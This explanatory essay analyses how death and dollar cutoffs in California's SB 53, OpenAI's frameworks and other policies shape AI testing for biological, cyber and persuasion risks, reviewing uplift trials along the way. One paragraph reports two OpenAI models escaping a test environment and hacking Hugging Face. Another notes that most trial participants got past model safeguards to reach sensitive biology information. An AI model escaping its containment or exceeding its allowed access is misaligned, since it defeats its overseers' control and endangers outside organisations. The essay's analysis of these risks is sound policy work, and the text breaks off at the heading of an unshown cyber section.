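# How counting harm in deaths and dollars shapes the testing of AI for biological, cyber and persuasion risks

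## The cutoffs in laws and company policies, and what they are for

Developers of the most capable AI models usually test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, evaluators try to find out whether the model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as cultivating a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network. The developer's own staff do much of this work, while outside research groups and government bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do some of it. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

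Nobody can test for every harm, so legislators and companies have to decide which harms are serious enough to test for. They have mostly done this by counting casualties and dollars. California's law on advanced AI, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Such a rule has a unit of harm (what it counts, here people and dollars) and a cutoff (the amount above which a harm qualifies). Lowering California's cutoff from 50 people to five would cover smaller attacks of the same kind, but not a covert campaign that swung an election, because such a campaign may cause no casualties or property damage.

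### From a definition of harm to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing its most serious risks, bases its tests on a definition of severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff write a threat model, an account of how AI could cause harm on that scale. They then use it to set a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards because it could lead to that harm.

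In biology, one threat model concerns terrorists who want to use a known agent but lack the skill to make it. An AI model reaches the corresponding "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it lets an expert develop a dangerous new agent or carries out the whole engineering process without a person. A model at High needs safeguards before release. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

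Neither threshold contains a number of deaths. The number does its work earlier, when OpenAI decides which threat models deserve a threshold at all.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy, written to meet the company's legal duties, OpenAI runs quick tests on each covered model before deployment. The tests are proxies for the real ability, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model is near a threshold. A low score can help rule out the ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so the company also considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and studies by third parties. If OpenAI still cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as if it had.

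In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical cyber threshold, the first of its models to do so. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The designation required stronger safeguards.

Slower evidence takes time and scarce expertise to gather, and companies now release models often. OpenAI says it therefore needs tests that scale, with deeper studies only from time to time. It puts biological evaluations ahead of chemical ones because biological threats could do more harm, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both. Severity therefore already influences testing within a single risk category. Nuclear weapons get less attention because much of the relevant information is classified, and OpenAI says it cannot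 fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

The Preparedness Framework has a formal version of this sorting. OpenAI tracks a capability closely, measuring it at each covered deployment, only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, as OpenAI defines that word.
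- The outcome would be new, in the sense that nobody could achieve it with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

The severity criterion directly counts deaths and dollars. A capability can also lose its place in regular testing by failing any of the other four criteria, for reasons unrelated to how harm is counted. Measurability is a serious obstacle even for favoured subjects such as cyber and weapons capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in a June critique of a proposed federal framework that these capabilities still lack agreed evaluation methods.

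The institute also objected that the proposal did not define "severe risk", though its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the phrase. This is a fair argument for numerical cutoffs. A cutoff of 50 people may be arbitrary, but a company can tell from it what the law requires it to look for. OpenAI gives another reason for its own, much higher cutoff. It wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and it says other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

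### The wording of the cutoffs

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". They must also summarise the results of those assessments when they release a model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk therefore affects testing through the company's own framework. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the law lets the company choose its methods and then requires it to follow the framework it has written.

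*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a different cutoff of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended act closely follows California's definition.

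xAI, which makes the Grok models, set its own figures in a 2025 risk management framework to determine which user requests call for heightened safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, so xAI's wording may have changed since.

| Text | People | Money | Qualifying cause or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user |
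| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Closely follows SB 53 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition; OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident; the framework covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
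| xAI, risk management framework (2025) | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion in damages | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure |

OpenAI appears twice because it uses two definitions. Both use the same units, but even on the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", the cutoffs in the Preparedness Framework are about 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money. A poisoning that killed 300 people would pass the cutoff in OpenAI's legal document but fall short of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework. The company acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The legal document also presents its figures as examples of severe harm ("including risks that…"), so the term isn't strictly limited to events of that size.

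Small differences in wording also change which harms count. SB 53 counts damage to property, which it defines as "tangible or intangible", while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage, which is broader and could include lost output. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the California figure as "economic damages", which is looser than the statute. SB 53 also counts a serious injury the same as a death, while OpenAI's legal document mentions only fatalities.

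OpenAI has already changed its numbers once. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the same hundreds of billions of dollars but referred only to harm to "many individuals", which the 2025 version changed to thousands. The numbers may change again, since the company has been rewriting the framework, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August. California's figures look more settled. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and developers the law applies to, but this requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

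### SB 1047 and the pairing of units with domains

Under all the definitions above, a harm qualifies if it causes either enough casualties or enough financial damage. SB 1047, California's earlier attempt at regulation, used different measures for different kinds of attack in its definition of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after criticism of its liability rules and its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down.

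For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the bill counted only mass casualties. It set no figure for "mass" and no dollar threshold, so an attack that killed few people but did vast financial damage by contaminating a city centre would not have qualified under that heading. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the bill accepted either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It applied the same two criteria to serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. The drafters' first intuition was to measure weapons attacks in casualties and cyberattacks in dollars, and the version that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 used only those measures.

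SB 1047 also had a fourth category, for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. SB 53 instead uses a closed list and applies both units, deaths and dollars, to every item on it.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which used California's figures. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have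 to persuade a federal court. No other agency could suspend a model.

Anthropic's draft takes its cutoffs from California's SB 53 but uses them for a different purpose. In SB 53 they determine what a company must look for and write about, so a higher cutoff means less paperwork. Under Anthropic's draft, the government may not block a model that falls below them, so raising the cutoffs would reduce its power to stop a model.

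Some critics objected to the figures themselves. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently "isn't really a problem", and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported the accusation that technology firms would be dictating how many deaths are acceptable. The first complaint applies to any cutoff, including SB 53's, but it is stronger against the draft because the Commerce Department would have no case when a risk fell just below the cutoff.

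Safety advocates focused on the draft's procedure. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, and found it much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, but the reported concession did not cover the figures.

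### The claim about persuasion

Every definition in the table counts people and dollars. These units suit biology and cybersecurity because a released pathogen kills and injures people, and a cyberattack leads to repair bills and stolen money. Persuasion, which covers any change of belief or behaviour through communication, could alter who governs a country without causing either kind of harm. This is the basis for the claim that the units favour biology and cyber over persuasion when companies decide what to test. OpenAI's practice seems to fit this claim, since its legal framework estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control but describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation as still exploratory. However, the units cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 2023 framework used nearly the same ones and set thresholds for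 persuasion, which the company dropped only in April 2025.

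## How a cutoff in deaths or dollars admits some risks and excludes others

Under a cutoff like the one in California's SB 53, an event qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The two kinds of harm are not added together, so an attack with 40 casualties and $900 million in damage does not qualify.

The rule has no variable for other kinds of harm, so a changed election result adds to D or M only if it also leads to deaths or destroyed property.

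### The qualifying share

A domain's qualifying share is the fraction of its total harm that comes from events large enough to pass the cutoff. It depends on whether the harm comes in a few large events or many small ones. The following invented example uses SB 53's limits but not the rest of its wording.

| Domain | Events | Total harm | Harm that qualifies | Qualifying share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
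| Biology | One attack a decade, killing 1,000 people | 100 deaths a year | 100 deaths a year | 100% |
| Cyber | 200 attacks a year at $50 million each, and one a decade at $2 billion | $10.2 billion a year | $0.2 billion a year | About 2% |
| Persuasion | One campaign that changes a million votes, with no deaths and no property lost | A million votes | None | Zero |

Together, the 200 ordinary cyberattacks cost $10 billion a year, but each is far below the cutoff. Only the $2 billion attack meets the cutoff, though its cost averages just $0.2 billion a year over ten years.

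These shares are sensitive to the limits in the rule. If legislators lowered the dollar limit to $40 million, the cyber share would rise from 2% to 100%. If they raised both limits to those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the cyber share would fall to zero. The biological share would too, unless an attack that killed exactly 1,000 people counted as harming "thousands" under the framework. The persuasion share is zero at every setting.

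SB 53 can cover a domain even if qualifying events cause only a small share of its damage. The test is whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event, so one plausible $2 billion attack is enough to include cyber. But a developer could satisfy the law while ignoring the 98% of cyber damage that falls below the cutoff.

### SB 53, clause by clause

The rest of SB 53's definition also affects which harms count, as a comparison with an earlier draft shows. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing, describes the bill when its casualty figure was still 100. By September, legislators had lowered the figure to 50, which on its own would have widened the definition, but they had also narrowed much of the wording around it. The committee's analysis for the September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes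 the narrowing to concerns from the bill's opponents.

The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law kept only "single incident". The change makes little difference in biology, because one release of a pathogen can infect people for months and still be one incident, but it matters a lot in cyber. Under the July wording, a gang that carried out 21 of the $50 million attacks as one scheme would have done $1.05 billion in damage and passed the limit. Under the final wording, each attack would probably count separately. The law does not define "incident", though, and a court might well treat malware that spreads by itself through thousands of companies as one. Influence operations usually consist of many messages over weeks or months, so "course of conduct" would have suited them better.

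OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no such clause. Part of the harm it associates with its High cyber threshold would come from AI automating existing kinds of attack and making them more numerous.

California's money limit covers damage to or loss of property. This wording hardly affects biology, since a serious biological attack would normally qualify on casualties. For cyber, stolen funds and destroyed data plausibly count, since the law covers intangible property. It is less clear whether a manufacturer could count the sales it lost while its factories were idle. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *catastrophic cyber risk expert panel report* (2023) bases the insurance industry's definition of a catastrophic cyber risk on financial impact and potential data loss, and describes such risks as ones that could cause wide-scale business interruption. A shutdown that insurers would call a catastrophe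 could therefore fall below California's limit.

Neither OpenAI's "economic damage" nor SB 53's wording covers a changed vote, but OpenAI's broader phrase might cover a market panic set off by a false story. SB 53 would mostly not cover such a panic, because a separate section of the law excludes any loss in the value of equity.

The July draft would also have made developers report any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury, or damage to money or property. The final law dropped damage to money or property from that list. If a developer lost control of a model and it wiped a company's data but hurt nobody, the developer would usually have no duty to report it unless the damage passed $1 billion.

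Under California's SB 53, a model has to "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the main cause. This suits biology, where a person would do the laboratory work and the model would supply some of the knowledge. The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required that the developer's actions be a substantial factor in the harm and that the harm be a probable consequence of those actions. SB 53's looser standard would in principle suit persuasion too, but an investigator would have to separate the effect of the model's messages from everything else that influenced voters.

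SB 53 also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form without an AI model. This exclusion matters mainly for biology, where the information itself is often the danger. It gives evaluators a reason to measure uplift, because a model that only repeats a textbook creates no catastrophic risk under the law.

**The closed list of conduct.** Finally, the harm must involve a model doing something on the law's list. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, helping with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The July draft had covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted text drops assistance, so a $2 billion attack appears to fall outside the law if a criminal directs the model through it step by step. If the one large attack in the invented example were of this kind,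 the cyber share under SB 53 would be zero. A developer that tested only for what the law covers would check whether a model helps people make biological weapons and whether it can carry out cyberattacks on its own.

### How the list excludes persuasion

Persuasion isn't on SB 53's list, so the law excludes most persuasion risks regardless of how many deaths or dollars of damage are involved. Suppose someone uses a model to write false rumours about a minority, and a mob that believes the rumours kills 60 people. The death toll is above the cutoff, but the deaths do not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 because the model did not help with a weapon, act without human oversight or escape anyone's control.

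If California added a third unit to the law, such as 100,000 votes changed by deception, the definition would still exclude an ordinary influence operation in which people direct the model. Legislators would also have to change the list to cover such an operation.

The law does cover some deception. Its list includes "theft by false pretense", so the law covers a model that, acting on its own, tricks people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident. The list also includes a model that evades its developer's control. If such a model then ran its own political campaign, it would satisfy the list, and the campaign would be excluded only because the law counts harm in deaths and dollars.

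Legislators were aware of the risks of persuasion. The committee's September analysis begins its discussion of malicious uses with propaganda, before cyberattacks and biological weapons. It mentions deepfakes meant to influence elections, research in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, and a secret experiment in which researchers used chatbots posing as real people to change the minds of Reddit users. It warns that such manipulation, at scale, could undermine democratic institutions.

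The analysis bases its list on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines, rather than on deaths or dollars. A working group of academics and policy experts, which Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, had advised legislators to concentrate on this kind of risk. The analysis argues that everything on the list used to require expert knowledge. Propaganda has never required much, which may be why it is missing. That would be a weak reason, though, given the committee's own examples, because no propagandist before chatbots could hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of a million voters.

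### Entry, rank and the size of the scenario

A definition of harm can keep a domain out of testing, lower its priority, or change the design of its tests. Showing that each effect occurred takes different evidence, and one can occur without the others.

Whether a domain is included depends first on any list of covered conduct, and then on whether someone can trace a path, even an indirect one, from the capability to enough deaths or dollars. For example, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, and the harm it describes is research accelerating until the company can no longer oversee its own systems or be sure of keeping them under human control. It does not express this harm in deaths or dollars, the only measures in its definition of severe harm. Presumably OpenAI thinks a loss of control could lead to both deaths and financial losses. Someone could argue the same about a stolen election that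 ends in dictatorship or civil war, so counting harm in deaths and dollars did not by itself require OpenAI to exclude persuasion.

A cutoff doesn't rank the events that pass it. An attack that kills 51 people passes California's cutoff, and so does a pandemic that kills five million. To rank them, evaluators have to compare the amounts of harm. OpenAI does this in places. It expects nuclear weapons to do much more harm than radiological ones, and it gives priority to research on nuclear weapons. Harms are harder to compare across domains. OpenAI associates its Critical biological threshold with millions of deaths, but for Critical cyber it refers to "catastrophe" from attacks on military or industrial systems and gives no figure. A harm with a number may seem larger than one without, even if nobody has compared them.

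The cutoff also affects how extreme the tested scenarios have to be. In the invented example, a developer concerned only with events that meet the cutoff would design its cyber tests around the $2 billion attack. It might test whether the model can break into well-defended systems unaided, which is close to OpenAI's wording. It might then learn little about whether the model makes a $50 million extortion easier. The problem is smaller in biology, where the example includes only a large attack. Evaluators cannot stage that attack, so OpenAI tests whether a model helps with five stages of it: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

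If a law covered persuasion but kept a very high threshold for harm, evaluators would need a test to stand in for a campaign that changes who governs a country. An experiment that moves a few hundred people's opinions by a few points would be a poor stand-in.

### The case for narrow cutoffs

The usual defence of a numerical cutoff is that outsiders can check it. After an attack, a regulator or a journalist can count the dead, but people could argue for years about whether there was "serious societal harm". When California's Department of Technology reviews which developers SB 53 should cover, it must likewise consider how simple the test for coverage is and whether parties other than the developer can verify the result.

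A numerical cutoff works well for computing power and revenue, which a developer can measure before it releases a model, but nobody can count the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. Before release, a company can use the cutoff to decide how severe a scenario to consider, and outsiders can check only whether its reasoning is sensible. Dollar figures can be hard to establish even after an attack. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that insurers struggled to model cyber risk because most organisations had no duty to report incidents, which left little good data on how often incidents happened and what they cost. Enforcement is another weak point. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

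A definition can also be checkable without a number. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, and OpenAI afterwards asked California to extend the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An investigator could establish whether conduct fits that description without estimating the damage.

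A stronger argument for a numerical cutoff is that it also limits officials' discretion. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. A vague standard would be worse for persuasion than for cyberattacks, because an official could use it against political opponents, which is much harder to do with a standard based on a death toll.

A narrow definition of harm can perpetuate itself. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. But companies only have to assess and report risks that fit the definition, so the law will produce plenty of evidence about weapons and cyberattacks and very little about persuasion. In a few years, legislators could take that lack of evidence as a reason to leave persuasion out again. The governor's working group recommended that policymakers be able to "change the metrics altogether" as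 well as update the numbers. It was discussing which developers to regulate, but the advice seems just as relevant to the definition of harm.

The remaining defence is OpenAI's argument that the worst cases deserve the most attention. This makes the 2% share for cyber less alarming than it looks, because banks, insurers and police already deal with $50 million attacks, while the developer is in the best position to find out before release whether its model could cause a $2 billion one. The argument fails for persuasion because a cutoff in deaths and dollars cannot identify the worst cases. A campaign that overturned a national election without bloodshed would score zero.

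## Biological harm counted in deaths

Ranking biological attacks by deaths roughly matches how much people fear them, since the worst imaginable attack would cause a pandemic that kills millions. Public health agencies also have long experience counting deaths, even where records are poor. They usually calculate excess mortality by estimating how many people would have died in normal times and subtracting that from the number who did die.

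The World Health Organization's (WHO) *World Health Statistics 2026* puts excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, about three times the 7.0 million that countries reported as COVID-19 deaths. The gap includes people who died because the pandemic disrupted their health care and, as WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* explains, people who died of the disease without being tested. Both counts are far above a cutoff of 50 deaths, so the difference between them doesn't affect whether a pandemic like this one passes it.

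### Two attacks and a pandemic on both scales

In 1984, followers of the religious leader Rajneesh contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon. They hoped to make enough voters ill that their own candidates would win a county election. The attack gave 751 people food poisoning, and nobody died. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) describes how epidemiologists studied groups of customers and employees to find out what had made them ill.

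The Oregon attack would meet California's cutoff only if food poisoning counts as a serious injury. It would not meet cutoffs that count only deaths, such as xAI's. The attackers' real aim was to change an election, and succeeding would not have added to the harm counted under either kind of cutoff.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing powdered anthrax to news organisations and congressional offices, infecting at least 22 people and killing five, according to Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011). The FBI, in a statement reproduced by the Homeland Security Digital Library, calls these the worst biological attacks in US history. Yet 22 casualties are fewer than half the number California's cutoff requires.

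Whether the letters would pass on money depends on whose estimate one uses:

- Researchers at Concordia University put the cost of checking and decontaminating buildings at $320 million, as reported in Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012).
- The FBI's estimate for the clean-up, which Government Executive cites, was $1 billion. One mail centre in Washington took more than two years and $130 million to clean.
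- Estimates of the Postal Service's damage and lost revenue ranged from $3 billion to $7 billion or more, according to Fox News (2015).
- Medical spending came to about $177 million. Zacchia and Schmitt (2018), in *Medical Spending for the 2001 Anthrax Letter Attacks*, found that the largest part went on people who sought preventive treatment with no sign that they had been near a letter.

The Concordia figure is well below California's property limit, and the FBI's equals it. The Postal Service's estimate exceeds the limit only if lost revenue counts as lost property, which is doubtful. California also requires a single incident. A release of a contagious disease meets that requirement, but the anthrax attacker posted several letters over weeks and the Oregon group went from restaurant to restaurant, so a court could treat either attack as a series of incidents.

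COVID-19 passes any of the cutoffs on deaths alone. In January 2021 the International Monetary Fund projected that the pandemic would also cause $22 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Swift action prevented Covid-induced recession from being three times worse, IMF says* (Derhally, 2021) reports that in July the fund put the loss at $15 trillion for the shorter period to 2024.

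The table compares the three events with the size limits only, leaving aside whether an AI model contributed.

| Event | People | Money | California's SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon salmonella, 1984 | 751 ill, none dead | Far below $1 billion | Passes only if food poisoning is a serious injury | Fails |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 dead, at least 17 others ill | $320 million to over $7 billion, depending on the costs included | Fails on people, uncertain on money | Fails |
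| COVID-19 | 22.1 million excess deaths, 2020–2023 | $15 trillion to $22 trillion in lost output | Passes | Passes |

The anthrax letters show that biological harm isn't only a matter of deaths. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged that the letters did not cause catastrophic illness or mortality but had "enormous economic and social consequences". In one poll that November, a third of Americans said they were taking precautions with their mail. SB 1047's weapons heading would not have covered an attack of this kind. A definition that accepts either deaths or dollars could include it for its economic damage, but would still leave out the fear, which was a large part of the harm.

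### Death tolls that nobody has observed

Together, the Oregon and anthrax attacks killed five people. The much larger death tolls used to justify biology's priority come from scenarios. Government Executive describes one in which a small plane releases anthrax spores and infects hundreds of thousands of people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the 2001 anthrax letters the worst case of bioterrorism in the country's history, but says their impact was small compared with the illness and death that could have resulted. OpenAI associates its Critical biological threshold with "millions of deaths", far more than any terrorist attack has caused. The company acknowledges that its safeguards may have to address harms that have never happened.

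Counting biological harm in deaths is reasonable. COVID-19 showed how much a contagious disease can harm a modern society, but not how likely anyone is to release one on purpose. If attacks have been rare because few people had the skill, AI could remove that obstacle, and the past would be a poor guide to future risk. If they have been rare because few people want to cause a pandemic, AI changes the risk much less. There have been too few attempts to tell which explanation is right or to calculate an expected yearly death toll.

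The closest thing to observed evidence comes from the companies' own monitoring. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research, as recounted in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). This is a count of concerning uses rather than deaths.

Counting biological harm in deaths makes forecasts look a little more precise than they are. A forecast of a million deaths is a judgement about a scenario, much like a judgement that a propaganda campaign could overturn an election, but it includes a number in a unit the law accepts.

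### From a death toll to a test

OpenAI attaches a death toll only to Critical, the higher of its two biological thresholds. The lower one, High, concerns help for novices. OpenAI links it to more frequent terrorist attacks with known biological agents but gives no number. For either threshold, evaluators have to test an ability, which they do by asking models questions, having people write plans with a model's help, or having people work in a laboratory.

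Asking a model questions is the quickest way to test it. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory problems, and a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even within their own specialities. Such tests become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about what new models can do. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk.

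An uplift trial, run with real people, comes closer to the threat that worries evaluators than a set of questions does, and it isn't necessarily more expensive. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, put the cost of the largest laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. But the trial took four people more than a year, and the models tested in a trial like this are out of date by the time it is finished.

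### What the uplift trials found

Novices with AI did far better than novices without it at a computer, and only slightly better, if at all, at a laboratory bench.

The computer result comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some participants could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models working alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting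 the best answers the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The rest had only the internet. On the main measure, completion of the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

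The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, even though its result looks like no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled the evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made people worse, to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

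One obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill that nobody can learn from text, but bad advice from the models is another. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on a step that needed only a computer. Many participants started the hands-on work with a plan that could not succeed. Among those whose plan was sound, as many as 41% completed the task in question. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift, and the 2025 result is weak grounds for reassurance about current models.

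**Plans for an attack.** Amazon's trial ties the casualty cutoff most closely to the test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Every scenario except the nuclear one set a goal of at least 100 casualties. Some people planned with an unreleased model, some with only the internet, and a third group planned without the model and then revised with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

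The researchers called uplift "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. They found no material uplift in biology by that strict standard. The experts also estimated each plan's chance of reaching its casualty goal. For biological plans made with the model, the lower of the two expert panels' average estimates was 2.6%, below a limit the researchers derived from the record of real attempts. The researchers call these estimates "projective" because nobody can carry out the plans to check them.

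Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and biology showed the least of the four domains. Amazon then added safeguards and found on retesting that the model no longer exceeded the limits. OpenAI tracks biology closely but puts radiological threats in a lower tier, which it researches rather than regularly measures. Ranking domains by possible deaths can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how much a model helps.

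The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a newer trial that changed the comparison by testing whether novices planned better with Beam, a new model, than with an existing one, Kimi K3. It concludes that neither offers material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The trial is therefore weak evidence of no effect. Comparing one model with another can also hide uplift, because two models that both help a great deal would show no difference. OpenAI avoids this problem in principle by measuring against the tools of 2021.

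These trials mostly measure how the average novice performs, but an attack needs only one person to succeed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from worked examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. A low average result doesn't refute their examples, which concern what a determined person might get from a model. But examples alone can't show how much the model added. People with some training may also gain more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. None of the trials above tested experts, the group that OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to.

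Very few researchers have tried to connect a trial result to the harm that justified the trial. One attempt is the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which asked forecasters what results from a future version of the laboratory trial would imply about the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They associated a fivefold uplift, nearly twice the upper end of the 2025 estimate, with a doubling of that likelihood. They forecast only the chance of an outbreak, which could be as small as Oregon's or as large as COVID-19.

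## Cyber harm counted in dollars

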